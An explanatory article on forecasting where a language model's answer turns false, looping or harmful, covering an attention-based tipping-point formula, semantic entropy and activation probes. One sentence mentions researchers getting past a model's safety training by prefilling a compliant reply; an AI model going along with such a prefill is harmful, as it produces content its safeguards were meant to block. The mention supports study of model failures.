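# Predicting when a language model's output will become unreliable

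## What it means to predict the onset of a failure

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text in small pieces, choosing each piece based on the text so far. A model can write several accurate paragraphs and then, in the same answer, cite a court case that never took place or fall into a loop of repeated phrases. Predicting the onset of a failure means saying in advance where in the output this change will happen. Two physicists at George Washington University claimed in April 2025 that trust in AI suffered because no science predicted when a model's output would "tip mid-response to become wrong, misleading, irrelevant or dangerous" (Johnson and Huo, 2025, *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior*).

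Those four adjectives are also their definition of "bad" output, which is broad enough to include a false date, an answer to a different question, and advice that could get a person hurt.

Users had noticed in passing that models can start well and end badly, and *Know When To Stop* (Spataru, Hambro and colleagues, 2024) measured this pattern. The researchers had Meta's Llama 2 write 500 short biographies. They split each biography into single facts, checked the facts, and looked for the point that best separated true ones from false ones. Their score is 1 when every true fact precedes every false one and about 0.5 when there is no order. Llama 2 averaged 0.78, and GPT-4 scored about the same although more of its facts were true. Because the score uses the best available split, even a shuffled list can score fairly well, so the stronger evidence is that the separation was statistically significant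 in more than 40% of Llama 2's biographies. The study covered only models from 2023 and one kind of text.

The order of accurate and false text in a model's output matters to anyone who checks it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a US federal court case, lawyers filed a brief that cited six nonexistent judicial opinions generated by ChatGPT. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) argues that a sound opening raises the danger, because a lawyer who finds the first paragraphs accurate may stop checking just before the fabrication.

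### How a model produces an answer

Suppose a user asks about Marie Curie's life and a model answers, "Marie Curie grew up in Warsaw and won two Nobel Prizes. She died in Vienna, where she had run a hospital for ten years." The first sentence is true, but Curie died in the French Alps and never ran a hospital in Vienna.

The model wrote these two sentences one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, rather than planning them first and then writing them down. Nearly all current models descend from the transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). In that design, each new token joins the input for the next step. Once the model has written "Vienna", it computes the rest of the sentence from a text in which Curie died in Vienna. Early tokens can therefore commit a model to a course. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), a study of how models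 fail to recall facts, cites work in which researchers got past a model's safety training just by writing the first few words of a compliant reply for it.

Earlier tokens influence later ones through attention heads. At each position a head computes a vector (a list of numbers) called the query, and for every position up to that one it computes two more, a key and a value. It then takes the dot product of the query with each key: it multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results. The dot product is large when two vectors are long and point in similar directions. The head divides each dot product by the square root of the key's length, $d_k$, and passes the scores through a function called softmax, which turns them into weights:

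$$a_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_i \exp(q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

The weights are all positive and sum to one. The head's result is the average of the values under these weights, $\sum_j a_j v_j$.

Because the weights always sum to 1, adding a token reduces the weights of the others. For example, if three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0 after the division, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding a fourth token with a score of 1 changes the weights to 0.53, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.20. The first token loses a fifth of its weight even though its score is still 2. As a text grows, the same total is spread over more tokens, and Johnson and Huo's formula for the tipping point depends on this dilution.

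A model has many attention heads across many layers (GPT-3 has 96 layers), and they all read from and add to a shared record, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) named the residual stream. At each token position, the stream begins as the learned vector for that token. Every layer reads the vector and adds its own result, so the stream at any depth is the starting vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. Attention heads carry information from one position to another, while the other main component of a layer, a small feed-forward network, works on each position separately. What one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, so researchers looking for signs of trouble inside a model often look there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, notes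 that outsiders often lack the access to a model's internals that this requires.

After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the current position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software that runs the model divides each score by a number called the temperature, applies a second softmax to turn the results into probabilities, and draws the next token from them. A higher temperature narrows the gaps between the scores, which makes the draw more random.

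Suppose a language model has written "She died in" and can continue with either "France", which is correct and has a score of 2, or "Vienna", which is wrong and has a score of 1. The model writes "Vienna" 27% of the time at temperature 1 and 12% of the time at temperature 0.5. It never does so at temperature zero, where the software always takes the top-scoring token (greedy decoding). If the two scores are swapped, greedy decoding produces the error on every run, and the model can write "France" only at a temperature above zero. A failure can therefore come from random sampling or from the scores themselves, and these cases call for different kinds of forecast. Johnson and Huo's 2025 derivation covers the second case, since their model always takes the top-scoring word. They leave the effect of random sampling to later work.

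A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines reported an experiment on this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The company gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd they diverged, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The prompt and the model's weights were the same each time, but the server processed requests from many users in groups. The size of a group affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which affects the rounding. When the company made the arithmetic independent of group size, all 1,000 texts were identical. The experiment shows that when two tokens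 are nearly tied, conditions that users can't see can determine which one the model outputs. It doesn't show rounding turning a good answer into a bad one, because neither version of Feynman's birthplace is false.

### Whether, when and how often

People who ask if a failure is predictable may have any of three questions in mind, and the Curie answer separates them.

One question is whether the output will fail. The Curie answer does, and a person can tell by reading the finished text, without identifying where the failure began.

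The onset of a failure is the first token of the failing part of an output. Suppose a model's answer is correct until it falsely states "She died in Vienna", where "Vienna" is the fifteenth token if every word counts as one token and punctuation is ignored. The onset is "Vienna", because "She died in" could still have led to a true statement. A forecast of the onset has to name that position, or at least raise an alarm before the text reaches it.

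The last is how often outputs of this kind fail. With the scores above and a temperature of 1, about 270 of every 1,000 answers that reach "She died in" would continue with "Vienna". Someone could know this rate exactly without knowing which answers will do so.

Published figures on unreliable output are often failure rates across many responses. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) cites a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which put 60 high-risk prompts to ChatGPT-4o 20 times each and found harmful content in 53% of the 1,200 responses. The share ranged from 44% for prompts about self-harm to 66% for prompts about eating disorders. Such figures help a parent or regulator judge a product, but they don't show where in a response the failure begins.

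Knowing when a response will fail includes knowing whether it will fail, but the reverse is not true. Even with the whole text available, it is harder to identify where a failure begins than to recognize that one occurred. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) had a language model mark which responses had fallen into repetition loops, which are among the easiest failures to see, and where each loop began. People who reviewed the marks upheld 97% to 99% of the verdicts that a response had failed, but they kept the marked onset in only 74% to 92% of those upheld cases.

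De Negri and colleagues also define terms for alarms. A monitor is a program that follows a model while it writes and raises an alarm when some score passes a threshold. An alarm at the twelfth token of the Curie answer, "She", is an early warning, because nothing false has yet appeared. An alarm at the twenty-first, "hospital", is a detection, because the failure has already begun and the reader may have seen "Vienna". An alarm on the onset token itself is also a detection. The lead is the position of the alarm minus the position of the onset, so it is −3 in the first case and +6 in the second. A negative lead is better, because only an early warning leaves time to stop the model, steer it or draw a new continuation before the failure begins. A test of monitors therefore has to record when each alarm came as well as whether it came.

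The onset is a position in the text. The error may have become likely or unavoidable inside the model before that position.

### Failures of different kinds

The Curie answer contains a hallucination, which is fluent output that is false or unsupported by the source it should be based on. Models also fail by repeating themselves until they reach the length limit, giving harmful advice, or going off topic. Spataru and colleagues classify going off topic as a loss of relevance, which they distinguish from losses of coherence and truthfulness.

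One text can combine several kinds of failure. In one study, a generated biography of Queen Suthida of Thailand states that she is a former flight attendant, then falls into a loop of false claims: a former actress, a former model, a former beauty queen, a former Miss Thailand, a former Miss Universe, a former Miss World. Output can also be harmful without being false, since instructions for a dangerous act may be accurate in every detail.

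There are reasons to doubt that these failures all have one cause. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, trace hallucinations alone to flaws in the training data, to the training process and to the way the model generates text, all of which can act together. Measurements taken during generation also suggest more than one cause. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) aligned 1,136 hallucinated passages at their first token and measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when one token dominates. On average, entropy rose from 1.18 to 1.66 at the onset. But De Negri and colleagues report that models generate repetition loops with high confidence. A monitor that detects only uncertainty might therefore catch the invented hospital in Vienna and miss the loop about Queen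 Suthida.

The jump is an average over many passages, though, and may not help much with a single sentence. In the Llama 2 biographies, Spataru and colleagues found little correlation between a sentence's entropy and its accuracy.

Johnson and Huo (2026), by contrast, argue that one mechanism, a competition for attention between desirable and undesirable content, applies to any definition of good and bad that a user supplies. If they are right, success in predicting one kind of failure should extend to the others. If the causes differ, each kind needs its own test, and success in predicting loops is only weak evidence that false claims can be predicted.

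### Four views

Researchers disagree about whether, and how precisely, the onset of a failure can be predicted. Johnson and Huo hold that a formula can give the moment of failure before the answer begins, using the prompt and the vectors that the model learned in training. Researchers who build probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, hold that signs of a coming failure can appear in the residual stream while the text still reads well. On a statistical view, one can forecast how often outputs of a given kind will fail, but not when a particular output will. The most sceptical view is that the onset cannot be predicted at all, either from the prompt or from the model's internal state.

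## The view that a formula fixes the moment in advance

Johnson and Huo (2025), in *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations*, look for the cause of failure in a single attention head. Commercial models differ in size, training data and safety measures, yet all of them sometimes start an answer well and end it badly. Johnson and Huo conclude that an explanation should start from something these models share, and every transformer has attention heads.

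The approach comes from physics, where the behavior of single atoms explains much about a solid. *Capturing AI's Attention* (Huo and Johnson, 2025) showed that an attention head does the same arithmetic as a set of interacting spins, the tiny magnets inside a material. The dot product of two tokens corresponds to the energy between two spins, and the softmax is the formula physicists use to average over such a system at a fixed temperature. *Testing the spin-bath view of self-attention* (Bhattacharjee and Lee, 2025) later applied this description to every head of GPT-2, a small model OpenAI released in 2019.

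Two of the pair's papers passed peer review in 2026. *Physics of Generative AI's Atom*, in AIP Advances, deals with the single head. *Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts* (Johnson and Huo, 2026), in PNAS Nexus, gives a formula for the shift from good to bad output. The rest are preprints, which authors post online before peer review, including the February 2026 paper with the fullest worked example and the July 2026 paper that extends the theory to many layers.

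### From attention weights to a formula

In February 2026 Johnson and Huo sorted everything a model reads or writes into four kinds. In a conversation about the shape of the Earth, A is neutral ("Is it flat?"), B is desirable ("Round"), D is undesirable ("Flat") and C is anything else. In the April 2025 paper that introduced the tipping formula, they had used G for good and B for bad. Each letter stands for one vector, and a conversation is a string of letters.

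A real attention head multiplies each token's vector by learned matrices to get its query, key and value. The simplest form of the theory sets these matrices to the identity, which leaves the vectors unchanged. The same vector then serves as a token's query, key and value, and the head also scores a possible next output against it.

Suppose a conversation consists of the symbols $P_1, P_2, \dots$ and the head has so far answered with $n$ Bs. The latest symbol is a B, so B is the query. The head's weighted average of all the vectors is called the context vector, $c$:

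$$c = \frac{1}{Z}\left[\sum_i e^{P_i \cdot B/T}\,P_i \;+\; n\,e^{B \cdot B/T}\,B\right]$$

$Z$ is the sum of all the exponentials, and dividing by it makes the weights add up to 1. $T$ is an effective temperature that represents the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ inside the head. It is separate from the sampling temperature, which is zero here.

The next output is the one whose vector has the larger dot product with $c$. B's lead over D is therefore

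$$c \cdot B - c \cdot D = \frac{1}{Z}\left[\sum_i e^{P_i \cdot B/T}\,(P_i \cdot B - P_i \cdot D) \;-\; n\,e^{B \cdot B/T}\,(B \cdot D - B \cdot B)\right]$$

The first term in the brackets comes from the prompt and stays the same however long the answer gets. The second grows by the same amount with every B. If $B \cdot D$ is larger than $B \cdot B$, each B that the head writes takes a fixed amount off B's own lead, and at some point the lead drops below zero and D wins. Setting the lead to zero and solving for $n$ gives the tipping point, the number of desirable outputs before the first undesirable one:

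$$n^* = \frac{\sum_i (P_i \cdot B - P_i \cdot D)\,e^{P_i \cdot B/T}}{(B \cdot D - B \cdot B)\,e^{B \cdot B/T}}$$

The result is rounded up, because the head can't write a fraction of a B.

In the April 2025 paper, Johnson and Huo described the cause as attention "spreading so thin it suddenly snaps". The algebra is more exact. The prompt keeps the answer good, and its share of the attention shrinks as the answer grows. This dilution does harm only if the Bs that replace the prompt pull the head toward D more strongly than toward B; otherwise, the answer becomes safer as it grows.

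### A worked example

The February paper illustrates the formula with the two-dimensional vectors A = (0.4, −0.3), B = (0.8, 0) and D = (0.9, 0.5). The conversation so far is ACCA, and the example compares two versions of C. The arithmetic below uses $T = 1$.

The denominator is the same in both cases. $B \cdot B$ is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and $B \cdot D$ is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so the denominator is 0.08 × exp(0.64) = 0.08 × 1.896 = 0.1517. Each symbol in the conversation adds its own term to the numerator. The last column of the table gives that term divided by 0.1517, which is the number of steps by which one such symbol delays the tipping point or brings it forward. The rows for B and D show the effect each would have if the conversation already contained one.

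| Symbol P | P·B | P·D | P·B − P·D | exp(P·B) | Term in numerator | Effect on n* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (0.4, −0.3) | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 1.377 | 0.1515 | +1.00 |
| C = (0.2, 0.2) | 0.16 | 0.28 | −0.12 | 1.174 | −0.1408 | −0.93 |
| C = (−0.2, −0.2) | −0.16 | −0.28 | 0.12 | 0.852 | 0.1023 | +0.67 |
| B = (0.8, 0) | 0.64 | 0.72 | −0.08 | 1.896 | −0.1517 | −1.00 |
| D = (0.9, 0.5) | 0.72 | 1.06 | −0.34 | 2.054 | −0.6985 | −4.60 |

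With C = (0.2, 0.2), which points partly toward D, the numerator is 2 × 0.1515 − 2 × 0.1408 = 0.0213. Dividing by 0.1517 gives 0.14, so n* = 1. With C = (−0.2, −0.2), which points away from D, the numerator is 2 × 0.1515 + 2 × 0.1023 = 0.5075. Dividing by 0.1517 gives 3.34, so n* = 4.

The first output needs a separate check because the latest symbol is then A rather than B. In the first conversation, each A gets a weight proportional to exp(A·A) = exp(0.25) = 1.284, and each C gets exp(A·C) = exp(0.02) = 1.020. Before division by $Z$, B's lead is 2 × 1.284 × 0.11 − 2 × 1.020 × 0.12 = 0.038, which is positive, so the head outputs B. After one B, the lead becomes 0.0213 − 0.1517 = −0.130, and the head outputs D. In the second conversation, the lead is still 0.5075 − 3 × 0.1517 = 0.052 after three Bs and falls to −0.099 after a fourth.

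The example allows only B and D as outputs. If the head could also write neutral content, it would write A instead of B, by a narrow margin, for the first two outputs of the second conversation. The formula would then have to be applied to the longer conversation ACCAAA, where it gives 5.34, or six Bs instead of four. In 2025 Johnson and Huo described successive switches, first from A to B and then from B to D, and applied the formula to each pair in turn. So n* counts the desirable outputs, and it gives the position of the failure in the text only if the head writes nothing else first.

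The tipping point also depends on the choice of $T$. GPT-2's keys have 64 entries, so $\sqrt{d_k}$ is 8. With $T = 8$ and the same vectors, the first conversation would tip immediately and the second would tip after six Bs.

### Immediate, delayed or never

For a prompt that consists of A alone, the formula divides all cases into three regimes, which Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, set out in full:

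- Tipping is immediate if $A \cdot D$ exceeds $A \cdot B$. The prompt itself pulls the head toward D, and n* = 0.
- Tipping is delayed if $A \cdot B$ exceeds $A \cdot D$ but $B \cdot D$ exceeds $B \cdot B$. The prompt starts the head on B, and the Bs then wear down their own lead.
- Tipping never happens if $A \cdot B$ exceeds $A \cdot D$ and $B \cdot B$ exceeds $B \cdot D$. Every B makes the next one more secure.

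Moving D while keeping A and B from the worked example produces all three.

| D | A·B − A·D | B·D − B·B | Formula | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.90, 0.10) | −0.010 | 0.080 | below 0 | D at once |
| (0.90, 0.50) | 0.110 | 0.080 | 0.998 | D after 1 B |
| (0.82, 0.50) | 0.142 | 0.016 | 6.44 | D after 7 Bs |
| (0.78, 0.50) | 0.158 | −0.016 | none | B for ever |

Shifting one coordinate of D by 0.08 moves the tipping point from 1 to 7, and shifting it by another 0.04 removes the failure. The formula divides by the difference between $B \cdot D$ and $B \cdot B$, so when that difference is small, a slight error in measuring the vectors causes a large error in n*. A forecast of the regime can still be correct when such errors make the forecast of the exact step wrong. Near a border between regimes, even the regime is uncertain, and Johnson and Huo treat a near tie between $A \cdot B$ and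 $A \cdot D$ as a warning that chance may decide the outcome.

A single head that tips after a delay never recovers, as long as only B and D compete. The squared length of the vector $D - B$ is positive, and expanding it shows that $D \cdot D - B \cdot D$ is larger than $B \cdot D - B \cdot B$. In the delayed regime the smaller difference is positive, so the larger one is too, and each D strengthens D's lead. Using D as the new query also shifts attention toward the symbols that favor D. In the April 2025 paper, bad output therefore continues indefinitely after the tip. Real answers can contain one false sentence followed by true ones, which the one-head formula can't describe.

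### Why the undesirable vector has to be longer

Delayed tipping depends entirely on $B \cdot D$ being larger than $B \cdot B$, which is odd because one would expect a vector to match itself better than it matches any other.

The dot product of two vectors is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Writing $|B|$ for the length of B and $\theta$ for the angle between B and D, the condition becomes

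$$|B|\,|D|\cos\theta > |B|^2, \quad\text{or}\quad |D|\cos\theta > |B|$$

A cosine is never greater than 1, so D has to be longer than B for the output to tip to D. In the worked example, B has length 0.8, D has length 1.03 and the angle between them is about 29 degrees, which is just enough. If D is shortened to 0.8 without changing its direction, $B \cdot D$ falls to 0.56 and the head writes B forever. Greater length alone isn't sufficient. In the last row of the table above, D has length 0.93 and the output still doesn't tip to D. If all vectors had the same length, delayed tipping could not occur in this version of the theory.

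Johnson and Huo compute everything from raw vectors rather than from cosines, which compare only directions. They do this because attention uses dot products, which also depend on the vectors' lengths. They report cosine differences only as a sign that a case lies near a border.

This reason is incomplete because most current models rescale each vector before it reaches an attention head, so the head never receives the raw lengths that the formula uses. This step, called layer normalization, appears in the starting equation of the February derivation. Huo and Johnson (2026) also note in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* that every block of GPT-2 receives inputs of normalized length.

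The theory has a reasonable answer to part of this objection. Rescaling the context vector multiplies its dot products with B and D by the same number, so it doesn't change which is larger. But the target vectors, which the model uses to score its possible outputs, can still differ in length.

Learned matrices offer a better solution, because they can tip the head toward D even when B and D have the same length. Take B = (1, 0) and D = (0.8, 0.6), which both have length 1. With identity matrices, $B \cdot D$ is 0.8, less than $B \cdot B$, so the head never tips. Now suppose the head's value matrix rotates every vector by 30 degrees in the direction from B to D. Each B in the conversation then contributes (0.87, 0.5) to the average. The dot product of this contribution is 0.99 with D and 0.87 with B, so each B pulls the head toward D.

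The requirement about length is therefore specific to the simplified head. The general requirement is that desirable output, after the model has processed it, raises the score of undesirable output more than it raises its own. Some learned matrices would have this effect and others wouldn't, so it has to be measured for a given topic and model.

### What the prompt and the training decide

Every quantity in the formula comes from the prompt or from the vectors the model learned in training. Johnson and Huo conclude that the tipping point is "hard-wired" from the moment the answer begins, even if it comes much later.

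If a model always takes the top-scoring token, the prompt determines the whole text, including any failure in it, before the first word is generated, apart from the rounding effects that Thinking Machines measured. Anyone can find the moment of failure without a formula by letting the model finish and reading the result. A formula adds something only if it finds that moment with less computation than generating the answer. The claim at issue is that a formula can do this, which is much stronger than the claim that the moment is determined.

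Sampling makes the point of failure less deterministic. Johnson and Huo expect a higher temperature to blur the transition but keep its overall shape, so the same prompt would fail at somewhat different points on different runs. If so, n* marks the middle of a range of possible failure points.

In the April 2025 paper, the formula also implies that being polite to a chatbot hardly matters. Words like "please" and "thank you" have little to do with the topic of an answer, so their vectors should be nearly perpendicular to those of both the good and the bad content. A perpendicular vector has a dot product of zero with B and with D, so its term in the numerator is (0 − 0) × exp(0) = 0. The polite word takes some attention away from the rest of the prompt, but this lowers the scores of B and D in the same proportion.

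A second set of vectors from Johnson and Huo's 2025 paper also shows the effect: A = (0.383, −0.321, 0), B = (0.820, 0, 0), D = (0.866, 0.500, 0) and C = (0, 0, 0.500), which is perpendicular to the others. The prompt A gives 2.65, so n* = 3. The prompt ACCA gives 5.29, so n* = 6. The two Cs add nothing, so the whole increase comes from repeating A.

The same paper also includes a C that isn't perpendicular, (−0.150, −0.200, 0), and again gives politeness as an example of such content. By the formula, each such C would add about 1.3 steps. So the theory doesn't settle whether politeness matters. Under the theory, politeness has no effect if the vectors of polite words are perpendicular to those of the answer. The April paper predicts that they are but doesn't measure it, since all its data come from simulations of a single head. In a real model, "please" might also change how later layers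 process the words around it.

Content related to the topic does move the tipping point, making it later if the content matches B better than D and earlier if it matches D better. In the worked example, one earlier D brings the tipping point 4.6 steps closer, which would explain why a conversation that has gone wrong once tends to go wrong again. The effect of a match is exponential. If A keeps its direction but becomes ten times as long, the tipping point for the prompt A rises from 1 to 178. A developer, or a user with a well-chosen prompt, could in principle raise n* above the length of any answer the model is allowed to write.

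One consequence of the formula is harder to accept: each B in the prompt makes the tipping point come exactly one step sooner, just as a B in the answer does. In the delayed regime, a user who fills the prompt with correct statements about the Earth would therefore make the false one appear sooner. The April 2025 version of the formula has an explicit term for this effect, which subtracts the number of good words in the prompt.

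The formula also ignores the order of symbols. It adds one term per symbol, so ACCA and AACC give the same number, even though their first outputs can differ because they end in different symbols. Yet according to the February paper, the order of earlier content helps determine whether the answer is good or bad in the GPT-2 conversations it presents.

Models track token order by adding position information to each token's vector, and this alone can cause a tip. Huo and Johnson gave a single head the prompt "THEY ARE" and a vocabulary of four words, including GOOD = (0.4, 0.3, 0.1) and EVIL = (0.4, 0.15, 0.4). The dot product of GOOD with itself is 0.26 and with EVIL is 0.245, so each GOOD should make another GOOD more likely. But with position vectors added at a weight of 0.1, the head switched from GOOD to EVIL within its first 100 outputs. The position vectors, which the tipping formula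 leaves out, caused the switch.

### From one head to many layers

A commercial model is much more complex than a single attention head. Huo and Johnson's July 2026 preprint is their most developed attempt to account for that difference, and it treats the one-head formula as a special case.

It begins with the residual stream, to which each layer adds the result of attention. Suppose the vectors of all positions stand side by side as the columns of a table $R$, and each column of a second table $H$ holds the attention weights that one position gives to itself and the positions before it. With the learned value matrices set to the identity, a layer multiplies $R$ by $I + H$, where $I$ stands for the copy that passes through unchanged. After $\ell$ layers,

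$$R^{(\ell)} = R^{(0)}\,(I + H^{(1)})(I + H^{(2)})\cdots(I + H^{(\ell)})$$

Huo and Johnson call this product of layers a propagator, a physics term for the rule that carries a system from one state to a later one. Multiplying out the brackets gives $2^\ell$ terms, one for each route information can take by skipping or entering the attention step at each layer. A model with 12 layers, like the smallest GPT-2, has 4,096 routes. The preprint's general version keeps the learned value matrices and allows many heads per layer.

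The next step is to follow the last position, from which the model reads its next output. If the conversation consists of one A followed by Bs, the vector at that position is always a mixture of A and B. Call A's share of the mixture $m$. Up to a scaling factor, the state is $mA + (1-m)B$. The head favors D when the dot product of this state with $D - B$ is positive, and B when it's negative. Setting it to zero gives the wall equation, which states how small the prompt's share must become before the output tips:

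$$m^* = \frac{B \cdot (D - B)}{(A - B) \cdot (B - D)}$$

For the vectors in the February example, this threshold is 0.08 / 0.19 = 0.421. A is neutral, but it alone keeps the head on B, and when A's share at the last position falls below 42%, the next output is D. Physicists call the moment when a moving quantity first reaches a boundary a first passage, and the failure is the first passage of the model's state across the boundary between B and D.

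With one head and no skip, A's share after a single B is 0.4207, just below the wall at 0.4211, which agrees with the formula's value of 0.998. With the skip, the last position keeps a full copy of its own B, and A's share after the first layer drops to 0.21. More layers raise it again, because each one mixes in vectors from earlier positions that hold more of the prompt. In this example the share is 0.33 after two layers and 0.35 after three, and then it stops rising. By then the last position's vector is so long that it matches itself far better than anything else, so the position gives itself nearly all the attention. The head still writes D after one B, whatever the number of layers.

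Huo and Johnson find the same pattern in their example. Additional layers delay the tip, but the delay levels off, and about five effective layers are enough to describe a stack of up to 20. If the model rescales its vectors at every layer so that attention stays evenly spread, the prompt's share keeps growing and the delay increases without limit. Whether the delay levels off or keeps growing with depth therefore depends on normalization and the learned weights.

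Huo and Johnson's wall equation leaves out most of the model. It sets layer normalization and all learned matrices to the identity, sets the contribution of the feed-forward networks to zero, drops position information and allows one head per layer. Their general propagator is exact for a model reduced to attention alone, but it needs the attention weights from an actual run, and these change whenever the model adds a token. Computing them means running the model, so the propagator doesn't save the work of generation.

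They defend the simple version with two kinds of evidence. First, when they removed the feed-forward networks from GPT-2, and then the normalization as well, it still tipped into repetition, though with different words and sometimes at a different point, so attention is enough to produce this kind of failure. Second, in work reported in May 2026, Johnson and Huo built one complete transformer block with ten heads, normalization and a feed-forward network, and ran it from 50 random starting points. Attention alone tipped at step 4. The complete block tipped at step 5 in 40 of the 50 runs, and at step 5.1 on average.

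The shift was only one step, but the test was an easy one because the block's attention matrices were close to the identity, with a little random noise added. This made the block similar to the simplified head from the start. A trained model's matrices could be very different. Johnson and Huo write that learned layers reshape the dynamics and can replace a permanent switch to D with alternating runs of good and bad output. In PNAS Nexus, they compare their picture to a paper plane, which can't capture every detail of modern aviation.

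### Applying the formula to a real answer

Because a real model has no single vector for "desirable", Johnson and Huo construct one by feeding six desirable phrases, such as "The Earth is round", through the model and averaging the vectors at the second-to-last layer. They do the same with six undesirable phrases to get D. Each average is the center of a basin, a region of the model's internal space whose states lead to one kind of output. Once the averages for a topic are known, following a conversation takes only a few dot products per token, far less computation than running the model.

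With this procedure, B and D stand for whole phrases or sentences rather than tokens, so even a perfect value of n* identifies only the phrase or sentence where the failure begins. The prompt also has to pass through nearly the entire model before the formula can use it, because vectors from the first layer gave wrong predictions. The method makes its forecast after the model has written one token. The forecast still comes before almost all of the answer, but it depends on the model's internal state as well as the prompt.

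The greater difficulty is choosing D. A developer can write down in advance what undesirable output looks like for self-harm or vaccine misinformation, but this is harder for an error like the invented hospital in Vienna. Forecasting that error would require a D basin for false statements about where Marie Curie died, and anyone who could list those statements would already know the answer was wrong. Johnson and Huo point out that the formula extends easily to several undesirable basins, but each still needs its own phrases. At best, the theory could forecast when a model will move toward a known kind of bad output, and it is much less useful for errors nobody has thought of.

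## The view that a failing model shows signs a monitor can read

Johnson and Huo's formula depends on a theory of why a model fails and on phrases that describe the failure in advance. Researchers who build monitors try to do without either. They assume only that something measurable differs when a model is about to fail or has begun failing. If so, they can find the difference by comparing many good outputs with many bad ones, without knowing why the model fails.

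Such a monitor could catch the invented hospital in Vienna even if nobody had listed false statements about Marie Curie, but it might not catch it in time.

### Disagreement among several answers

A model that lacks a fact often answers anyway. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* repeats a common explanation, that training rewards fluent answers rather than admissions of ignorance. Without the fact, the model can give different answers to the same prompt. SelfCheckGPT, a 2023 method, therefore samples several responses to a prompt and treats disagreement among them as a sign of error.

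Simple measures of disagreement confuse wording with meaning. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different texts but the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by comparing meanings. Their method draws ten answers to a question and puts two answers in the same group if each one implies the other. It then computes the entropy of the groups, where $p_k$ is the share of the answers in group $k$:

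$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

The standard version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it. A simpler version, for models whose probabilities aren't available, counts the answers instead and performs about as well.

With the earlier 27% chance of "Vienna" instead of "France", ten answers to the question of where Curie died might include seven that say France and three that say Vienna. The entropy is then −(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3) = 0.250 + 0.361 = 0.61. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed, 0.69 if they split evenly between two places, and 2.30 if they named ten different places. A method that counted wordings instead of meanings could also give 2.30 if all ten answers named France but phrased it differently.

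Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers disagree, but it doesn't show which of them is right. If seven answers are "Vienna" and three are "France", the entropy is the same whichever answer is correct.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions, ranging from trivia and biology to mathematical word problems. They scored each method by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy that ignores meaning and 0.70 for a method that asks the model whether its answer is true.

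The grouping step also makes mistakes. When Llama 2 dated the launch of a British television service to "1998" in some answers and "1 October 1998" in others, the program treated these as different meanings and raised a false alarm.

For a short question, semantic entropy forecasts whether the answer is likely to be wrong, and a program can compute it before showing the user anything. The share of sampled answers with each meaning also gives a rough estimate of how often the model would give that answer. In a longer text, the method can flag a false claim only after the model has written it, so it doesn't predict where an error will begin. To apply it to biographies by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues had to wait until the text was complete, split it into 150 claims, and have a model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times.

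The other drawback is the extra computation. Generating ten extra answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and the program may have to compare up to 45 pairs of answers in both directions. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) adds that high semantic entropy can't distinguish a fact the model never learned from one it failed to retrieve.

### Probes on the model's activations

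Another approach uses less compute by looking for signs of failure inside the model while it writes a single answer. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the shift to this approach from methods that sample several answers. In 2024, Kossen and colleagues trained probes to estimate semantic entropy from a model's activations, which removed the need for extra samples. Newer probes learn to recognize errors directly, without estimating entropy.

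Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained such probes to flag invented names, dates and citations. They had several open models write long answers about people, scientific topics and court cases, and Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web to check each name or date. This gave them a label for every token. The probe then learned a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that turn the activations $h_i$ at token $i$ into a probability:

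$$p_i = \sigma(w \cdot h_i + b)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The probe reads a layer about 95% of the way through the model. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens, because an error is often concentrated in one place. For example, in "born in 2002", only the last two digits may be wrong.

On long answers by Llama-3.3-70B, this simple probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, while a version of semantic entropy adapted to long text reached 0.71. A stronger variant, which also trains small additions to the model's earlier layers, reached 0.90. The additions can change the model's output, so Obeso and colleagues recommend a training penalty that keeps it close to the original. The simple probe doesn't change the model and adds almost no computation to generation.

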